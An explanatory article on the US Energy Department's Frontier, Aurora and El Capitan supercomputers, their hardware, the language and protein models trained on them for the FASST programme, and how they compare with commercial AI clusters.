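# Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan: the US Energy Department's exascale supercomputers as the computing base for FASST

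## What are the three machines, and why did FASST start from them?

Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan are the three fastest American machines in the TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of the world's supercomputers. The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns all three and runs them at national laboratories in Tennessee, Illinois and California. DOE bought them mostly to simulate clouds, engines, new materials and ageing nuclear weapons. In 2024 it proposed also using them as the starting point for a national AI programme called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST).

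David Turk, then deputy energy secretary, announced FASST on 7 May 2024, when Frontier was still the fastest machine in the world. According to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024), Turk asked the audience to imagine a model like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry". The roadmap followed in July, with the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The plan had four pillars:

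- AI-ready data, meaning DOE's experimental and archival data in a form that developers can train on
- computing infrastructure and platforms for AI at the largest scale
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI models and systems
- applications in science, energy and national security

The case for putting FASST in DOE relied heavily on the department's supercomputers. Jennifer Granholm, then energy secretary, said FASST built on the department's role as "the nation's steward of advanced supercomputing". On its *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page, the DOE Office of Science says its exascale computers and their software will "power future generations of frontier AI". It is less obvious how a supercomputer leads to trustworthy AI rather than just more AI. DOE's answer, as far as it gave one, was that computing on this scale would let its own researchers study the properties of large AI systems.

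Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski tried to put FASST into law with the U.S. Congress' *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), or S. 4664. The introduced text, archived in AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years. It would also have required at least eight AI research centres at the national laboratories and 500 newly hired researchers. A Senate committee replaced the whole text in November 2024, and the bill never became law. FASST had no funding of its own. According to Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer who left a DOE laboratory for the AI infrastructure industry, it lapsed once the Biden administration left office. An executive order of November 2025 created its successor, the Genesis Mission, for which DOE is building new AI supercomputers.

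### Why one chip has several speeds

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and an exaflop/s is a billion billion (10^18) of them per second. The figure means little unless you know how long the numbers are. FP64, the 64-bit format that most simulations use, holds about 16 significant decimal digits. BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, holds between two and three. In BF16, 256 plus 1 is rounded to 256, because the next number the format can hold is 258. A simulation that steps a fluid forward a million times needs to keep small additions like that, but neural network training can mostly do without them because each step is a noisy estimate anyway.

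A chip can process short numbers faster because they need less circuitry and less memory traffic. AMD (2022) lists the peak speed of the MI250X, the AMD chip in Frontier, at 47.9 teraflop/s (trillions of FLOP per second) for ordinary FP64 work. That doubles to 95.7 teraflop/s when a program can use the chip's matrix units, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. The matrix units reach 383 teraflop/s in BF16, four times their FP64 peak, because each compute unit does 1,024 operations per clock tick in BF16 and 256 in FP64 (AMD, 2023). Frontier has 39,424 of these chips, so its GPUs have a combined peak of 1.9 exaflop/s for ordinary FP64 work, 3.8 for FP64 on the matrix units and 15.1 for BF16.

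The TOP500 ranks machines by High Performance Linpack (HPL), a test of the speed a machine sustains while solving an enormous set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic (FP64). "Exascale" means at least one exaflop/s on this test, and Frontier scores 1.353. In a companion test, HPL-MxP, machines do much of the work in shorter number formats and then refine the answer to 64-bit accuracy. Frontier scores 11.4 exaflop/s on that test (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2026). Neither score measures how fast a machine trains a model, which also depends on moving data.

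### The Exascale Computing Project

Hardware on this scale is of little use without programs that can run across tens of thousands of GPUs, which ordinary scientific codes could not do. DOE addressed this through the Exascale Computing Project, which grew out of an initiative that the department formed in 2016. The project ran for seven years, cost $1.8 billion and finished its technical work in March 2024. More than 2,000 people took part. They delivered 25 applications, more than 70 software products and a common stack of over 100 libraries, according to the project's *“Forward” Projects Boost U.S. Leadership in Advanced Computing and Artificial Intelligence*. Most of the applications were simulations, such as climate models fine enough to resolve how clouds form. Machine learning was already used in a few places, including a cancer application that trains large numbers of models on medical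 data (Exascale Computing Project, 2024).

The project also paid chip and system makers to do research. In 2017 its PathForward programme awarded contracts to AMD, Cray, HPE, IBM, Intel and Nvidia. The contracts provided over $260 million in public money, and the companies added more than $170 million. Earlier rounds from 2012 to 2015, FastForward and DesignForward, had spent another $197 million. DOE paid at most 60 per cent of the research costs, and the companies kept the intellectual property. Laboratory staff gave the companies "proxy apps", cut-down versions of DOE's scientific codes, so that designers could see how a planned chip would handle the full codes.

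The laboratories bought the machines under contracts separate from the vendor research programmes, and some PathForward research was never used in any of them. De Supinski, Livermore's technology chief and a technical lead on all three vendor programmes, distinguished this long-range research from the engineering work funded as part of a purchase, which goes into the delivered machine.

DOE had set the vendors a target of 20 megawatts per exaflop/s, because an exascale machine built from older parts would have needed something like its own power station. The project reports 14.5 for Frontier, apparently by dividing 29 megawatts by the machine's theoretical peak of 2 exaflop/s, both figures from an Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility training talk. Measured by sustained HPL speed, Frontier needs about 18 megawatts per exaflop/s, which still meets the target. El Capitan needs about 16 and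 Aurora 38.

### The hardware

The counts below come from the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Frontier User Guide*, the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Aurora Machine Overview* and a system comparison by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The speed and power figures come from the June 2026 TOP500 list (TOP500, 2026). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons.

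| | Frontier | Aurora | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Argonne, Illinois | Lawrence Livermore, California |
| Owner within DOE | Office of Science | Office of Science | NNSA |
| Start of service | 2022 | Hardware complete June 2023; open research awards for 2025–26 | Commissioned 2024 |
| CPUs | 9,856 AMD EPYC | 21,248 Intel Xeon Max | Inside the GPU package |
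| GPUs | 39,424 AMD MI250X | 63,744 Intel Max 1550 | 46,080 AMD MI300A |
| Memory per GPU | 128 GB | 128 GB | 128 GB, shared with CPU cores |
| HPL result | 1.353 exaflop/s | 1.012 exaflop/s | 1.809 exaflop/s |
| Power | 24.6 MW | 38.7 MW | 29.7 MW |
| Who may use it | Outside researchers, by competitive review | Outside researchers, by competitive review | NNSA laboratories, for classified work |

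Sources differ on how many chips El Capitan has. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Reference Systems* lists 44,544, which is four for each of the 11,136 compute nodes (individual servers) in Lockwood's *El Capitan*. The laboratory's comparison lists 11,520 nodes, about 3 per cent more.

Memory is the first constraint for AI. A common training recipe needs around 16 bytes per parameter, including the gradients and the optimiser's running averages. Each of Frontier's GPUs consists of two halves, or tiles, which software treats as separate GPUs with 64 GB each. One tile can hold the training state of roughly four billion parameters, with no room left for the data passing through the model. Larger models have to be split across tiles, which makes the links between tiles important.

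On Frontier, the bandwidth of those links drops quickly with distance. A tile reads its own memory at 1,600 GB/s. It exchanges data with the other tile in its package at 200 GB/s and with the other tiles in the node at 50 to 100 GB/s. The eight tiles in a node share a 100 GB/s connection to other nodes, or 12.5 GB/s each. Anyone training a large model on Frontier has to arrange the calculation so that the heaviest traffic stays inside a node.

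Each Aurora node has six GPUs, again with two tiles each, and a direct link between every pair. It also has eight network cards, compared with four in a Frontier node. The cards run at the same speed on both machines, so each Aurora tile gets about 17 GB/s of network bandwidth. Aurora has nearly 8 pebibytes of GPU memory in total, compared with a little under 5 on Frontier and 5.6 on El Capitan, so on paper it has the most room for large models.

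El Capitan's MI300A chip, made by AMD, combines CPU cores and a GPU in one package with a single pool of memory, so programs don't need to copy data between them. On Frontier, that copy crosses a link that carries 36 GB/s in each direction. The drawback of El Capitan's design is that each node has only 512 GB of main memory, whereas a Frontier node has another 512 GB of slower memory attached to its CPU, which is useful for storing data during training.

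None of the three machines uses Nvidia GPUs, for which developers write most AI software first. AMD's programming system, HIP, is close enough to Nvidia's CUDA that tools can convert much of the code, but AMD's chips can handle the same calculations differently. Oak Ridge warns users against FP16 and recommends BF16, the other common 16-bit format, because AMD's MI250X rounds very small FP16 values to zero and some models then fail to converge.

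Aurora had the most difficult development of the three machines. DOE and Intel announced it in 2015, and the last of its 10,624 nodes was installed eight years later, as Shilov (2023) reported in *The Aurora Supercomputer Is Installed*. Its GPU was a new Intel design, and a further delay to that chip in October 2021 set the machine back again. The Next Platform noted that Intel raised the GPU's advertised peak from 45 to 52 teraflop/s in 2022, which would have implied a machine of 3.31 exaflop/s, but TOP500 lists Aurora's peak at 1.98 exaflop/s, or at most about 31 teraflop/s per GPU. Aurora passed one exaflop/s in 2024 using 9,234 nodes, 87 per cent of the machine, according to Intel's *Aurora Supercomputer Ranks Fastest for AI*. Its TOP500 score has not changed since. In July 2025 DOE chose 25 projects for time on Argonne's supercomputers, including Aurora, as AIwire's *Happening Now* reported.

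### El Capitan and its open companion

El Capitan, the fastest of the three machines, is off limits to most researchers. It sits in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's Secure Computing Facility and is mainly used to help certify the nuclear stockpile without test explosions. A milestone report from the laboratory gives 30 September 2025 as the completion date for certifying that the system was ready to join the classified computing environment. Staff at the NNSA laboratories also use it for AI, including in fusion research, according to Digital Engineering's *AMD Powers Fast Supercomputer, El Capitan*.

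Unclassified work at Livermore goes to Tuolumne, which has the same architecture as El Capitan at a tenth of the size. It has 1,152 nodes, 4,608 MI300A chips and a peak of 0.289 exaflop/s in FP64. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory records that it ranked tenth in the world in November 2024. Its users model the climate and earthquakes and search for drugs. A national programme of open AI research built on these machines would therefore have had Frontier, Aurora and Tuolumne, because El Capitan itself was available only for FASST's security work.

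### Where they stand in November 2026

American machines no longer lead the TOP500. LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, entered the list in June 2026 at 2.198 exaflop/s and kept first place in November. El Capitan is second at 1.809 exaflop/s, followed by Frontier, Aurora and Germany's JUPITER Booster (Xinhua, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*, 2026). The top ten were the same in both lists.

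LineShine's lead is narrower than it looks, at least for AI. El Capitan has the higher theoretical peak, 2.821 exaflop/s against 2.736, according to figures quoted in Scientific American's *China’s LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings*, but LineShine reaches a larger share of its peak on HPL. LineShine has no GPUs, so it gains little from lower-precision arithmetic. On HPL-MxP it reaches 7.92 exaflop/s, behind El Capitan at 16.7, Aurora at 11.6 and Frontier at 11.4.

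The ranking is losing some of its meaning. Only 27 systems on the November list are new, the fewest ever by what TOP500 (2026) calls "a wide margin". Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, connects this with AI data centres, which are buying up the new hardware. Most of these commercial systems never appear on the list.

### Did DOE help create today's AI chips?

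The Department of Energy (DOE) claims to have helped develop the foundations of AI, as well as owning machines that can run it. Its *What is Super Intelligence?* ("super intelligence" is now the department's term for AI) states that critical components of today's GPUs "were initially developed via DOE's early investments in high-performance computing". Finkel (2026), acting head of the DOE office that funds computing research, listed "Foundations for AI revolution" among the things the office had pioneered. If these claims are right, they are a good argument for FASST, because public money steered the hardware once and could do so again.

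Lockwood disputes this in *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or*, a public reply to DOE's 2024 request for comments on the plan. The low-precision matrix unit, which Nvidia calls a Tensor Core, is the part of a modern GPU that matters most for AI. In 2018, Summit, Frontier's predecessor at Oak Ridge, became the first flagship supercomputer to have them. Yet by Lockwood's reading, neither Summit's launch announcement nor its later scientific results gave them any prominence. Lockwood concludes that Summit "had no bearing" on the innovation that produced them.

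That is a weak argument from silence. A press release is a poor guide to what went into a chip's design years earlier, and Nvidia had been taking DOE research money since 2012. But the project's own history of the vendor contracts doesn't support the claim either. It describes work on efficient processors, memory, networks and storage, all of which AI clusters need, but not on the Tensor Core. Matthew Bolitho, the Nvidia executive it quotes, says PathForward "gave us a mandate to do work now" on technologies the company was already considering. He is describing an earlier start on Nvidia's own ideas, and the project that published the article had paid his company.

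The evidence is much better for AMD. Its engineers trace the MI300A's central idea, putting CPU, GPU and memory in one package, to the DOE programmes, and the Exascale Computing Project calls PathForward's funding essential to Frontier's processors. The resulting chips also went on general sale. The Italian energy company Eni has two machines in the current top ten, one with MI250X chips and one with MI300A. The claim about efficiency is less precise. DOE credits the project and its industry partners with a 200-fold improvement, while Oak Ridge's training talk gives 150-fold, measured from Jaguar, a 2009 machine that predates the project's parent initiative by seven years.

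So DOE can fairly say that it helped AMD become a serious maker of AI chips. It has shown much less evidence that it influenced the Nvidia chips on which the commercial AI boom largely ran. Lockwood's point about DOE's present influence is harder to answer. When he wrote, four customers accounted for almost half of Nvidia's quarterly revenue, and each was buying more than DOE's computing programmes could afford. PathForward gave its six companies an average of about $14 million each per year in public money over three years.

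## What AI models have been trained and evaluated on them?

Research teams have trained several language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters to completion on Frontier and Aurora. They have also run models of up to a trillion parameters, but only long enough to measure speed. Researchers used El Capitan to predict the shapes of 41 million proteins before the machine was moved to classified work. Testing a finished model takes far less computing than training one, and Argonne has done some of its testing on smaller systems.

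### Splitting a model across tiles

Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, count 16 bytes of memory per parameter for training: 2 for the weight in BF16, 2 for its gradient (how the weight should change), 4 for a more exact 32-bit copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages kept by the optimiser. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 112 GB before any text passes through it, nearly twice what a 64 GB tile holds. Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, count 14 bytes, because they allow 4 for the gradient and include only one of the averages. At 14 bytes each, a trillion parameters would still need at least 219 tiles.

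The simplest way to use many tiles is data parallelism, in which every tile holds the whole model and processes different text, and the tiles average their gradients after each step. This saves time but not memory. In sharded data parallelism, each tile stores only a slice of the optimiser's data, updates that slice of the weights and sends the result to the other tiles. Across 3,072 tiles, this cuts the memory needed on each tile from 16 bytes per parameter to about 4, so a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 28 GB per tile. Stronger versions also slice the gradients and the weights, and fetch each layer just before using it, which increases traffic between tiles.

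Tensor parallelism splits the weight matrices inside a layer across several tiles, which compute the layer together. The tiles have to combine their partial results in every layer, so Dash and colleagues advise keeping tensor parallelism within a node, where the links are fast.

Pipeline parallelism gives each group of tiles a block of consecutive layers and passes the data from one group to the next. The last tiles wait for work at the start of a batch, and the first ones wait at the end. With *p* stages and a batch cut into *m* pieces, the wasted share is roughly (*p* − 1)/*m*. The Oak Ridge layout for a trillion-parameter model had 64 stages and 1,600 pieces, which gives about 4 per cent. With only 100 pieces it would be 63 per cent, so pipelines need batches large enough to cut into many pieces.

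Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, which replace part of each layer with many small networks called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token (a word or piece of a word). Placing the experts on different tiles saves a lot of memory, since the experts hold most of the parameters, but tokens then have to be sent to their experts and back in every layer.

### Frontier

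In December 2023 Dash and colleagues reported how fast Frontier could train large models. They converted training software written for Nvidia chips to AMD's system and searched for good settings. A model with 22 billion parameters reached 38 per cent of the tiles' peak 16-bit speed, one with 175 billion reached 36 per cent and one with a trillion reached 32 per cent. Each copy of the trillion-parameter model occupied 512 tiles. Adding copies to go from 1,024 to 3,072 tiles did not reduce the speed per tile.

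These were speed tests, and the team said it wasn't trying to produce accurate models. The trillion-parameter model first ran for ten steps. The largest test used only 4 per cent of Frontier's tiles, and there is good reason to doubt that the result extends to the rest. Each copy of the model processed 1,600 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, so six copies processed about 20 million tokens. That is more than the 16 million that the team gave as the largest batch used to train any open model. Filling Frontier would take 154 copies and about 500 million tokens per step. Past a certain batch size, more text barely improves the averaged gradient, so extra tiles no longer reduce the number of steps much. Dash and colleagues also warn that training can diverge.

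Yuan, Dash and colleagues (2025) built *X-MoE*, software for mixture-of-experts models, which put a heavier load on Frontier's network. With existing software, up to 75 per cent of the tokens sent out were redundant copies, because a token going to several experts on one node crossed the slow link between nodes once for each expert. X-MoE sends one copy and duplicates it on arrival. It also saves memory and bandwidth by not padding each expert's input with zeros. The team used it to run a model with 545 billion parameters on 1,024 tiles, ten times larger than the largest that other software could fit.

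The model ran slowly, at a combined 10.44 petaflop/s, or about 5 per cent of the tiles' 16-bit peak. Beyond 256 tiles, exchanges of tokens took more than ten times as long as average, which the team attributed to longer routes and other users' traffic. The test showed that such a model fits on Frontier, but training it there at that speed would be a poor use of the machine.

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping et al., 2025) describes a finished model, Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters in eight layers. Huginn runs data through its middle four layers repeatedly, which lets it use more computation on harder questions. It averaged 32 passes during training, equivalent to a network 132 layers deep. The design suits Frontier because a model that has few parameters but does a lot of arithmetic needs to move little data between tiles.

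The team trained Huginn on 795 billion tokens using 4,096 tiles, in 21 sessions of up to 12 hours, most of them in early December 2024. Each tile ran at 52 to 64 teraflop/s, or 27 to 33 per cent of its peak, compared with 109 teraflop/s in a single-node test. To reach even that speed, the team had to write its own gradient-averaging code to get around a problem with AMD's interconnect. Two earlier attempts failed. In one, the model's internal state became the same for every token, and in the other, the model learned to ignore the repeated passes.

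Huginn did better at school-level maths than most of the fully open models in the comparison. It scored only 31 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25 per cent. OLMo 2, a contemporary open model with 7 billion parameters, scored 61 per cent, but it was trained on five times as many tokens.

### Aurora

The Mula models, which Vooturi and colleagues at Intel described in April 2026, are the clearest evidence that Aurora can train a language model from start to finish. The team trained two of the models on 4 trillion tokens, using 3,072 GPU tiles. Mula-1B uses all its parameters for every token. Mula-7B is a mixture of experts that uses only 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters for any one token, so the two models need about the same amount of computation per token.

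| Model | MMLU | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mula-1B | 25.9 | 60.3 |
| Mula-7B | 47.3 | 67.0 |
| OLMoE (Allen Institute for AI) | 50.5 | 68.5 |

OLMoE has the same architecture as Mula-7B and was trained on the same dataset, but for 1.3 passes instead of one. Few people train models on Aurora's type of GPU, so it was worth checking that Aurora's software does the arithmetic correctly. It probably does, since Mula-7B's scores follow OLMoE's closely throughout training.

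The team also started training models with 20, 100 and 220 billion parameters but stopped each at 100 billion tokens, because it only wanted to show that they would run. It split the largest model's experts across the 12 tiles of a node and its layers across eight nodes, so one copy took 96 tiles. It then increased the number of tiles from 384 to 12,288 and kept about 90 per cent of the speed per tile. That is a good result, but it covers just under a tenth of Aurora's 127,488 tiles. The batch also grew with the number of tiles, so the result doesn't mean the model would reach a given quality 32 times sooner.

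AuroraGPT is Argonne's attempt to build a language model for science. *AuroraGPT*, a project page from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), describes it as a pilot for the general-purpose science models that FASST envisioned. The plan was for models with 8 billion to 400 billion parameters or more. The first large one, AuroraGPT-7B, was trained on 2 trillion tokens.

*Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the team had made more progress on the amount of training text than on model size. It had finished training a 2-billion-parameter model on 7.77 trillion tokens, moving from general text to a second mix and then to maths and code. Two runs of a 20-billion-parameter model had covered 13 and 3 per cent of their planned tokens. An 80-billion-parameter run on 512 nodes broke down at step 14, after about 6,100 node-hours, when its numbers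 overflowed. Runs with two other optimisers had failed even sooner. Foreman blames 16-bit arithmetic on very wide matrices, though two months earlier the team had still listed the cause as an open question.

*Production Pre-Training at Scale* (Foreman, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) describes another, less visible failure, in a training set-up that kept its master copy of the weights in BF16. Some weights started at exactly 1, and the next larger number BF16 can hold is about 1.008. Updates to these weights were around 0.000016, so they were all rounded away. The training loss fell as expected, but the model scored close to chance on a simple science test after 17,000 steps. The team switched to a 32-bit master copy, which accounts for 4 of the 16 bytes per parameter.

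The facility's rules also make it harder to train small models. INCITE, the main award programme for time on these machines, favours jobs that use at least a fifth of the computer, or about 2,000 nodes on Aurora. The 2-billion-parameter model used 256. Training a small model on 2,000 nodes with data parallelism means using an enormous batch, and Foreman and colleagues summarise the result as "bad model, unstable training". Splitting each copy of the model over more tiles helps, but requires more communication. This mismatch seems more basic than a software bug, because the policy exists to reserve the machine for work that needs all of it.

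Training runs also have to handle hardware failures. Bad nodes killed at least five AuroraGPT jobs in two weeks. Both Aurora teams now reserve spare nodes and swap them in automatically. Vooturi and colleagues keep two checkpoints (saved states of the run) and overwrite the older one, so the other is still usable if a node fails during saving. They also watch for nodes that keep running but produce invalid numbers. On 23 May 2026, an AuroraGPT job stopped producing output without an error message. After 30 minutes, a watchdog program killed the job, replaced a node chosen by guesswork and restarted the job.

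Argonne has put the training code on GitHub and offers AuroraGPT models through its inference service, which runs models for researchers. *AuroraGPT* (Thakur, 2025) lists four AuroraGPT versions among the service's roughly 30 models, most of which come from companies such as Meta and Alibaba. Only Argonne staff and users of its computing facility had access then. By June 2026, the service was open to scientists across DOE's laboratories and the Genesis Mission (Woodie, 2026, *New AI Inference Service Now Ready for Science at Argonne*).

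### El Capitan and Tuolumne

Livermore used El Capitan and Tuolumne to produce training data for OpenFold3, another group's model. OpenFold3 is an open alternative to AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Laboratory experiments have determined too few structures to train such a model, so its developers also train it on structures predicted by an existing model, a method called distillation, which AlphaFold's licence forbids.

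Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Record-Breaking Protein-Folding Workflow* (2025) reports more than 41 million predicted protein structures. The laboratory says its software, ElMerFold, ran 17 times faster than the original prediction program. Pleasanton Weekly, quoting the laboratory, gives a sustained rate of 2,400 structures per second. At that rate, 41 million structures would take less than five hours.

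The work suits a supercomputer much better than training a language model does, because each protein is a separate job and the tiles hardly need to exchange data. Running ElMerFold during El Capitan's open shakedown period also exposed hardware bottlenecks that LLNL and AMD then fixed. An outside team repeating the work would now have to use Tuolumne.

### How far is this from a trillion parameters?

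Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, 2 to run the model forwards and 4 to compute the gradients. Training a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. At 32 per cent of Frontier's BF16 peak of 15.1 exaflop/s, the run would take 25 million seconds, or nearly 300 days. This assumes no failures, exclusive use of Frontier and a solution to the batch-size problem.

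The same calculation can be used to compare the finished models. For Mula-7B, it includes only the active parameters. Because of Huginn's repeated passes, training it takes about as much compute as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters.

| Model | Parameters used in the sum | Tokens | Training compute | Time on all of Frontier at 32% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mula-7B | 1.3 billion | 4 trillion | 3 × 10^22 FLOP | 2 hours |
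| AuroraGPT-7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10^22 FLOP | 5 hours |
| AuroraGPT-2B | 2 billion | 7.77 trillion | 9 × 10^22 FLOP | 5 hours |
| Huginn | 32 billion | 0.795 trillion | 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 9 hours |
| Trillion-parameter example | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | Nearly 300 days |

Lockwood accuses DOE of talking about trillion-parameter models while training small scientific ones. These figures support this, since the example needs about 4,000 times the compute of Mula-7B and 800 times that of Huginn. Argonne even belongs to the Trillion Parameter Consortium, which has more than 80 member organisations.

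There is still a decent case for small models. A model of the weather or of proteins doesn't need training in law or French, and the supply of good data often limits it before the number of parameters does. Researchers have trained Argonne's *AERIS* (2025), an Earth-system prediction model, on Aurora. Small runs also take less computing time to reveal mistakes. Finding the rounding bug in a run that occupied the whole machine for most of a year would have wasted much more computing time, with every other user locked out.

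The case for small models is weaker for a general scientific assistant, which AuroraGPT is meant to become. Mula-1B showed no real improvement on MMLU over 4 trillion tokens of training, while Mula-7B began to improve after about 1 trillion, although both use the same amount of computation per token. Some abilities seem to need more parameters. DOE's scientists also have access to better models. When about 1,500 of them spent a day testing AI on their own research problems in February 2025, they used models from OpenAI and Anthropic. DOE is also working with a company, Arcee AI, on Genesis-Science-1, an open-weight science model announced in 2026. Small models are therefore a sensible choice for specialised science, but they don't support the claim that these machines were about to produce a general model to rival the companies' own.

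### Testing for skill and testing for danger

An AuroraGPT group tests how well models do science. Thakur describes four methods: multiple-choice questions, open-ended problems, complete research tasks done with a scientist, and the study of everyday use. One multiple-choice set has 4,425 astronomy questions, which Google's Gemini wrote from review articles. People checked 200 of the questions. The set was probably too easy for the best models by 2025. SciCode, a harder test, breaks 80 research programming problems into 338 parts and runs the code that models write. A day of testing across nine laboratories in February 2025 produced more than 15,000 rated answers.

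Little of the evaluation work needs an exascale computer. In the best-documented example, described by ALCF, 15 models were evaluated with more than 50,000 requests through ALCF's inference service, which runs on Sophia, a cluster of Nvidia A100 chips, and Metis, a system from the chip company SambaNova. Aurora also has some part in testing. Thakur's 2025 talk lists it among the machines on which Argonne had installed the inference software, and ALCF includes evaluation on Aurora and Polaris, a smaller Nvidia machine, in AuroraGPT's plans.

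President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave DOE the separate job of testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The job covered nuclear, chemical, biological and other threats. The closest test in AuroraGPT's published plans is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Thakur lists it as a safety benchmark but gives no results. WMDP has no nuclear questions, although nuclear weapons are the threat DOE knows best.

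A test based on secret weapons knowledge needs a secure computer more than a large one. El Capitan is the only one of the three machines that does classified work, and the AI project that LLNL describes there is about proteins. ALCF's *Genesis Mission* says that Argonne's staff are now helping to build shared "evaluation and safety tools" for the Genesis Mission through ModCon, a group of laboratories. That description covers scientific AI in general and doesn't mention a weapons test.

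## How do they compare with commercial AI clusters?

Together, Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan have roughly the AI computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The largest commercial site has the equivalent of nearly 1.5 million. This gap is recent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists Frontier as the world's leading AI supercomputer in June 2022 and June 2023. By June 2024, a month after DOE announced FASST, a Meta cluster had overtaken it.

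### Why the TOP500 doesn't settle it

HPL measures FP64 speed, which is a poor guide to AI speed. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku have similar HPL scores of 0.56 and 0.44 exaflop/s. But Fugaku has no GPUs, and according to Pilz and colleagues' figures, Eagle is nearly seven times faster in the 8-bit arithmetic that some AI work now uses.

Most large commercial clusters aren't on the TOP500 list. Entry is voluntary, and an HPL run takes engineers and an expensive machine away from paying work. Competitors can also work out how big a machine is from its published score. Microsoft did submit Eagle, which came fifth in TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe's First Exascale System* (2025). Microsoft's much larger site in Atlanta isn't in the top ten, although Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that it has the computing power of 769,000 H100s.

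### Converting the machines to H100s

A machine's H100-equivalents are its chip's peak speed divided by an H100's, multiplied by the number of chips. Both speeds have to be "dense" figures. Vendors also advertise a figure twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros, and that is rarely true in training. An H100 does 989 teraflop/s in dense BF16, the value implied by Pilz and colleagues' conversions.

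The GPU counts below come from the laboratories. The speeds are the chips' peak speeds as published by their makers, AMD for Frontier and El Capitan and Intel for Aurora.

| | GPUs | Dense BF16 per GPU | Total | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 39,424 | 383 teraflop/s | 15.1 exaflop/s | 15,000 |
| Aurora | 63,744 | 832 teraflop/s | 53.0 exaflop/s | 54,000 |
| El Capitan | 46,080 | 981 teraflop/s | 45.2 exaflop/s | 46,000 |

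Aurora's figure is the least reliable, because its FP64 peak on the TOP500 is about 60 per cent of what Intel's advertised GPU speed implies. If its BF16 speed falls short by the same proportion, Aurora is equivalent to only about 32,000 H100s.

The estimates for Frontier and El Capitan are better supported. Pilz and colleagues count about 38,000 GPUs in Frontier, which gives 14,566 H100-equivalents. They put El Capitan at 22 per cent of a cluster with 200,000 H100-class chips, or 44,000, which fits the lower of Livermore's two published chip counts. The three machines therefore add up to between 93,000 and 115,000 H100-equivalents.

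Epoch AI has since changed how it compares chips. Its *AI Chip Users* (2026) uses their dense 8-bit speed, or 16-bit speed if they can't do 8-bit arithmetic. This doesn't change the figures for Aurora or El Capitan, whose chips, like the H100, run twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. Frontier's chips run no faster in 8-bit, so its figure would drop to about 7,600 H100 equivalents.

### How industry overtook DOE

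For their study of 500 AI supercomputers, Pilz and colleagues searched Google for terms such as "GPU cluster", one 12-day window at a time, from the start of 2019 to early 2025. They used GPT-4o to pick out names and chip counts, then checked each candidate by hand. A system qualified if, when it opened, it had at least 1 per cent of the leading machine's performance. Performance means the sum of the chips' advertised peak speeds, so the study measured how much hardware existed rather than how well anyone used it.

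The study covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. It includes about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the missing capacity is probably mostly private.

Even so, the private share of the capacity they found rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. According to Epoch AI, the public sector's total capacity also grew quickly, increasing 1.8-fold a year, but private capacity increased 2.7-fold. At those rates, one sector would have about 11 times the capacity of the other after six years if they had started level.

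In March 2025 the largest known cluster was Colossus in Memphis, built by Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 MW. El Capitan, which DOE had commissioned only the year before, had less than a quarter of Colossus's performance.

Colossus is no longer the largest commercial AI cluster. SpaceX has absorbed xAI and now rents the whole site to Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Colossus 2, the successor to Colossus, had an estimated 946 MW of IT power (the power available to the computing hardware) in September 2026. By late November Epoch AI had raised the estimate to 1,246 MW, with 1.475 million H100-equivalents. El Capitan has about 3 per cent as many H100-equivalents, and Frontier about 1 per cent.

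Pilz and colleagues projected from the trends they found that the leading machine would reach 500,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026. Colossus 2 had more than twice that by the summer. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, compared with every nine months in the earlier study.

| System | Date of figures | Chips | H100-equivalents | Power | Cost |
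|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 2026 | 39,424 | 15,000 | 24.6 MW | $0.6 billion |
| Aurora | 2026 | 63,744 | 32,000–54,000 | 38.7 MW | $0.6 billion or less |
| El Capitan | 2026 | 46,080 | 46,000 | 29.7 MW | $0.6 billion |
| Colossus 1 | March 2025 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |
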